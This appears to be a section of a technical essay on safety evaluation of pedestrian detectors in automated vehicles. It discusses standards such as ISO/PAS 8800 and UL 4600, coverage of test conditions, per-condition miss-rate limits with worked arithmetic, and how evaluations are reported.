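ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), known as ISO/PAS 8800, extends both standards to AI. According to its introduction, it can't give detailed requirements for reaching an acceptably low risk because AI has so many uses and changes so quickly, so it gives principles for building a separate safety argument for each project. It also covers systems that meet their requirements in only part of the input space. According to Patel and Jung, the developer has to identify such a case and report it to the team that builds the larger system. If the limit in the running example were a miss rate of 10%, the detector would meet it for near pedestrians but not for far ones, both by day and at night. The vehicle team could then lower the speed or add a sensor.

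ISO/PAS 8800 does not settle where the 10% comes from because, as Werling and colleagues observe, it assumes someone has already turned the vehicle's risk limit into targets for the AI component. Some of this may change, since ISO lists the 2022 edition of ISO 21448 as due for revision, and a study of a working draft for the next edition began on 3 July 2026.

UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, calls for a documented safety case and sets no pass mark for performance. Article 15 of the EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires high-risk AI systems to be appropriately accurate and robust, and their providers must declare the accuracy in the instructions for use. The article doesn't apply directly to road vehicles, which the Act leaves to the EU's vehicle approval rules. For the perception systems it does cover, a declared accuracy means little unless the provider also describes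 the mix of conditions in the test.

### What official tests vary

In 2024 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety agency, issued a rule requiring automatic emergency braking in new cars. The rule's tests include pedestrians in daylight and darkness, on a dry track in clear air. Euro NCAP, the European consumer testing programme, also tests braking for pedestrians by day and at night.

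The US rule, as NHTSA issued it, tests a child dummy running out from behind parked cars only in daylight, so no test combines darkness with occlusion. In the simulated example with rain, darkness and occlusion, darkness and occlusion together lowered recall by 20 points more than the sum of their separate effects.

Crash investigations cover conditions that track tests leave out. In October 2024 NHTSA opened an investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving software after four crashes in reduced visibility, from causes such as sun glare, fog and airborne dust. In one crash the car killed a pedestrian. To estimate how much reduced visibility raises the risk, the investigators would also need to know how far the cars drove in such conditions. If a fleet drove 5% of its distance in reduced visibility and had 20% of its crashes there, its crash rate per kilometre would be almost five times as high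 as in good visibility. Even this comparison wouldn't separate the effect of visibility from that of traffic, since the sun is low at hours when many people are on the road.

"Reduced visibility" combines conditions that need different remedies. Glare can overexpose part of an image, while fog lowers the contrast of distant objects. A camera that handles bright light better might therefore prevent crashes in glare but not in fog, so an evaluation should report the two separately.

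### Listing the combinations

To report which combinations a test left out, the developer first needs a list of all the relevant ones. Situation coverage provides this list by dividing the conditions around a system into a grid, so that the developer can check which cells the tests or requirements cover. Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems*, propose a version for degraded cameras. It is a position paper without test results, but it works through the steps in enough detail to show the difficulties.

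The starting point is an existing list of thirty factors that can disturb a car's camera. Experts drop those that affect only the frame rate or the number of lost frames, and keep those that change the brightness or position of pixels. They then give each factor a few states. A lens scratch, for example, can be insignificant, tolerable or bad enough to impair detection. They also record which factors tend to occur together. The resulting table has 22 factors in five types: manufacturing differences, ageing, usage, environment, and interactions with the rest of the car.

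Next, they combine the states within each type:

| Type | Factors | Situations |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing differences | 5 | 72 |
| Ageing | 4 | 36 |
| Usage | 6 | 108 |
| Environment | 3 | 12 |
| Interactions with the car | 4 | 24 |

The six usage factors have 144 possible combinations. Leaving out those in which an impact has not displaced the camera gives the 108 in the table. The other four grids contain every possible combination, so excluding combinations shortened the list very little. Expert judgement about what can't occur together therefore needs to be much more detailed to keep the list short.

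The grids have only 252 rows in total because they don't combine factors of different types. For example, low light is an environmental factor and a scratched lens is a usage factor, so no row contains both. Yet a scratch that does no harm by day may scatter the light of oncoming headlamps at night. Combining all five types would give about 80 million situations. A compromise would be to require every pair of states to occur at least once, whatever their types. This would include the scratched lens at night, but could still miss a failure that needs three factors at once.

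Each row then becomes part of a requirement. In their example, when the car is 50 m from a crossing, the detector has to identify and correctly locate the pedestrians on or near it under all the conditions in a given row. A single missed pedestrian would violate this requirement as worded. Werling and colleagues discuss a similar requirement, to locate pedestrians within 50 m to the nearest metre, and note that no current perception system can meet it with certainty. The developer therefore has to add a permitted miss rate and an error probability to each row. If the permitted miss rate is 1%, each row needs at least 299 failure-free sequences, so all 252 rows need at least about 75,000. Shahbeigi and colleagues leave the choice of which rows to test first to future work.

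The factors in these grids all concern the camera. A developer using the grids would also have to add scene properties, such as distance and occlusion, which mattered most in the rankings for camera-based pedestrian detectors.

### A limit met in every condition holds under any mix

Once the developer has a miss rate for each condition, the overall miss rate follows from how common the conditions are. If m(c) is the miss rate in condition c and w(c) is the share of pedestrians in that condition, the overall miss rate is

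M = Σ w(c) m(c) ≤ max m(c).

The inequality holds because the shares add up to 1. Replacing every m(c) with the largest one can only raise the sum, and the result is then the largest miss rate itself. For the 2,000 pedestrians in the running example,

M = 0.40 × 5% + 0.15 × 10% + 0.10 × 40% + 0.35 × 50% = 25%.

The four terms are for near pedestrians by day and at night, then far pedestrians by day and at night. No mix of these four conditions can have a miss rate above 50%. Patel and Jung use the same inequality for the share of wrong detections.

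A limit for each condition is therefore very useful to an operator. If the developer reduced the miss rate to 10% or less in all four conditions, the operator would know, without having to predict the traffic, that the overall rate would be at most 10% both in the town centre in June and on the main road in December.

A limit on the average miss rate gives much weaker protection. If the overall miss rate is at most L, the miss rate in one condition can be as high as L/w(c), so the limit is looser for rarer conditions. For example, if far pedestrians at night made up 10% of all pedestrians, the detector could miss half of them and still meet an overall limit of 5%, as long as it missed nobody else.

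The inequality also holds for losses, provided the mix is the same at both levels of the factor. The adjusted gap therefore can't exceed the worst-case loss, but the raw gap can.

Among other things, all this depends on each case belonging to exactly one condition. This holds for pedestrians sorted by light and distance but not for frames sorted by distance, as Patel and Jung caution, because one frame can contain both near and far detections. Suppose one frame has nine wrong near detections and one correct far detection, and the next has one correct near detection and nine wrong far ones. The share of wrong detections per frame then averages 50% for near detections and 50% for far ones, but 90% of all detections in each frame are wrong.

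The limit also holds only if the cases within each condition are like those in the test. If the developer in the running example had divided the data only into day and night, the miss rates would be 12% and 38%, and a limit of 40% would seem safe under any mix of the two. But on a road where all the pedestrians are far away, the detector would miss 50% of them at night, because the mix of distances within "night" would be different from the test. The limit also doesn't cover conditions that nobody tested, such as fog.

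The true miss rates must also meet the limit, but the developer has only estimates of them. The upper confidence bound on the miss rate must therefore be below the limit in every condition, with the permitted error probability divided among the conditions.

Finally, the detector has to work the same way in operation as in the test. If it uses a stricter confidence threshold in rain, the vehicle needs a signal that indicates rain. Patel and Jung note that errors in this signal have to count towards the limit. They also consider a common threshold for several conditions, which needs no such signal. For near and far distance, the common threshold never clearly exceeded the limit, but it kept fewer correct near detections than a threshold chosen for near distance alone.

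### A reporting table

Schnitzer and colleagues recommend recording the evidence for a safety case in a table that engineers can filter, with requirements that can be checked as true or false. They also warn that fixed thresholds for a single component can create false confidence, because their effect on the safety of the whole system may be unclear. A table for one factor should therefore include enough context for the vehicle team to judge the numbers.

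The table below describes the effect of darkness in the running example, with one entry per row. The last column lists what a real evaluation would need but the example can't supply.

| Item | Darkness | Missing from the example |
|---|---|---|
| Factor and range | Light: day and night | Light levels in lux, dusk, streetlights |
| Reference level | Day | |
| Measure | Recall | Confidence threshold, false alarms per image |
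| Held equal | Distance, in two groups | Road type, occlusion, clothing, weather |
| Raw gap | 26 points | |
| Adjusted gap | 6 points with the day mix, 7.25 with the combined mix, 8.5 with the night mix | Mix on the intended route |
| Worst-case loss and its setting | 10 points, far pedestrians | Losses for finer distance groups |
| Lowest recall and its setting | 0.50, far pedestrians at night | |
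| 95% interval | 3 to 11 points for the adjusted gap of 7.25, and 2 to 18 for the worst-case loss, if all pedestrians were independent | Interval that allows for pedestrians in the same sequence |
| Independent units | Unknown (1,000 pedestrians in each light) | Number of sequences, days and streets |
| Untested combinations | Town centre at night, main road by day | Which kinds of weather and occlusion occurred at each light level |
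| Source of data | Recorded drives on different routes | Dates, camera settings, checks of the labels |

The most serious gap is the missing control for road type. Because the day and night drives used different roads, the losses of 5 and 10 points measure the effect of darkness only if road type doesn't affect the system's performance on pedestrians at the same distance. If the main road has a more cluttered background, some of the loss is due to the road, and reweighting the data from these drives can't separate the two effects. A few night drives through the town centre and day drives along the main road would help more than recording another thousand pedestrians on the original routes.

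The intervals are also too narrow. For far pedestrians, the standard error of the loss is

√(0.60 × 0.40/200 + 0.50 × 0.50/700) = 0.039,

or 3.9 points, which gives a margin of about 8 points either way. This treats every pedestrian as independent. With the design effect of 2.9 from the earlier planning example, the interval for the adjusted gap would run from roughly 0 to 14 points. The same recordings could thus be compatible with almost no harm from darkness or with twice the estimated harm, and a reader who saw only "7.25 points" would have no idea of this.

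The separate losses for near and far pedestrians let an operator calculate the gap for their own route. Patel and Jung divide the work similarly. The vehicle manufacturer supplies the limit and the frequency of each condition, and the evaluation shows whether the detector meets the limit in each condition.

A claim that a detector meets its limit on wrong detections should state how many independent sequences support it and what share of correct detections the threshold lets through. A claim about recall should state the number of false alarms, since a detector can find more pedestrians by raising more false alarms. If a detector kept its recall at night by raising ten times as many false alarms, the report would show no effect of darkness unless the evaluator had fixed the threshold or included the false alarms.

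### Do worst-case figures block useful systems?

Some developers will object that a limit applied in every condition can keep a useful vehicle off the road because of a condition that hardly matters. Suppose darkness must not reduce performance by more than 8 points in any condition. The detector in the running example fails this rule because it loses 10 points on far pedestrians. But a shuttle travelling at 30 km/h can stop within about 11 m on a wet road, assuming the reaction delay and braking from the earlier stopping-distance example. If "far" means beyond 30 m, the shuttle still has time to detect these pedestrians as it gets closer. At 80 km/h the same vehicle needs about 60 m to stop, and the 10-point loss becomes a serious problem.

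A safety evaluation that reports a worst-case figure should also name the setting in which it occurs. An operator who knows the setting can limit the shuttle's speed and still run it at night. The developer should then recalculate the worst case over the settings that matter at the permitted speed.

Rare conditions are more difficult. If 0.2% of pedestrians appear in fog and the detector misses half of them, fog adds only 0.1 percentage points to the overall miss rate. In the running example, reducing the miss rate for near pedestrians by day from 5% to 4% would lower the overall rate by 0.4 points, because they make up 40% of pedestrians. A developer who wants to prevent as many misses as possible with a fixed budget should start with near pedestrians by day, but a strict worst-case rule would require starting with fog.

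Averages can hide dangers, and combining averages can hide much larger ones. Werling and colleagues give the example of a car that brakes if at least two of its three sensors detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters, the sensors miss the pedestrian 0, 1 and 2 times. Allowing for the limited data, they estimate miss probabilities of about 0.1%, 0.2% and 0.3%. If the misses are independent, the car fails to brake in about 1 in 90,000 encounters. They describe independence as an assumption for a first analysis.

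Now suppose that all the misses happen in heavy spray, which occurs in 1% of encounters. The averages are the same, but in spray the sensors miss 10%, 20% and 30% of pedestrians. Even if their misses are independent within the spray, at least two sensors miss the pedestrian in 9.8% of those encounters. The car therefore fails to brake in about 1 in 1,000 encounters overall, roughly 90 times the rate calculated from the averages. An engineer with only the three average miss rates could not discover this.

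The case for reporting the miss rate in each condition separately is stronger than the case for always using the worst condition to decide whether a system passes. Readers can calculate the average from the separate miss rates and the traffic mix, but they can't recover the separate rates from the average. The average is still necessary when the acceptance criterion is a number of accidents per kilometre.

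Whether a bad condition should keep a vehicle off the road depends largely on whether the vehicle can recognise it and respond safely. If the vehicle reliably detects fog in time to slow down or stop, poor recall in fog at full speed is a reason to restrict its operation in fog, and it can keep driving in clear weather. If it can't reliably do so, it will sometimes enter fog at full speed, and the developer has to show that the risk in fog is acceptable too, however rare fog is on the route.
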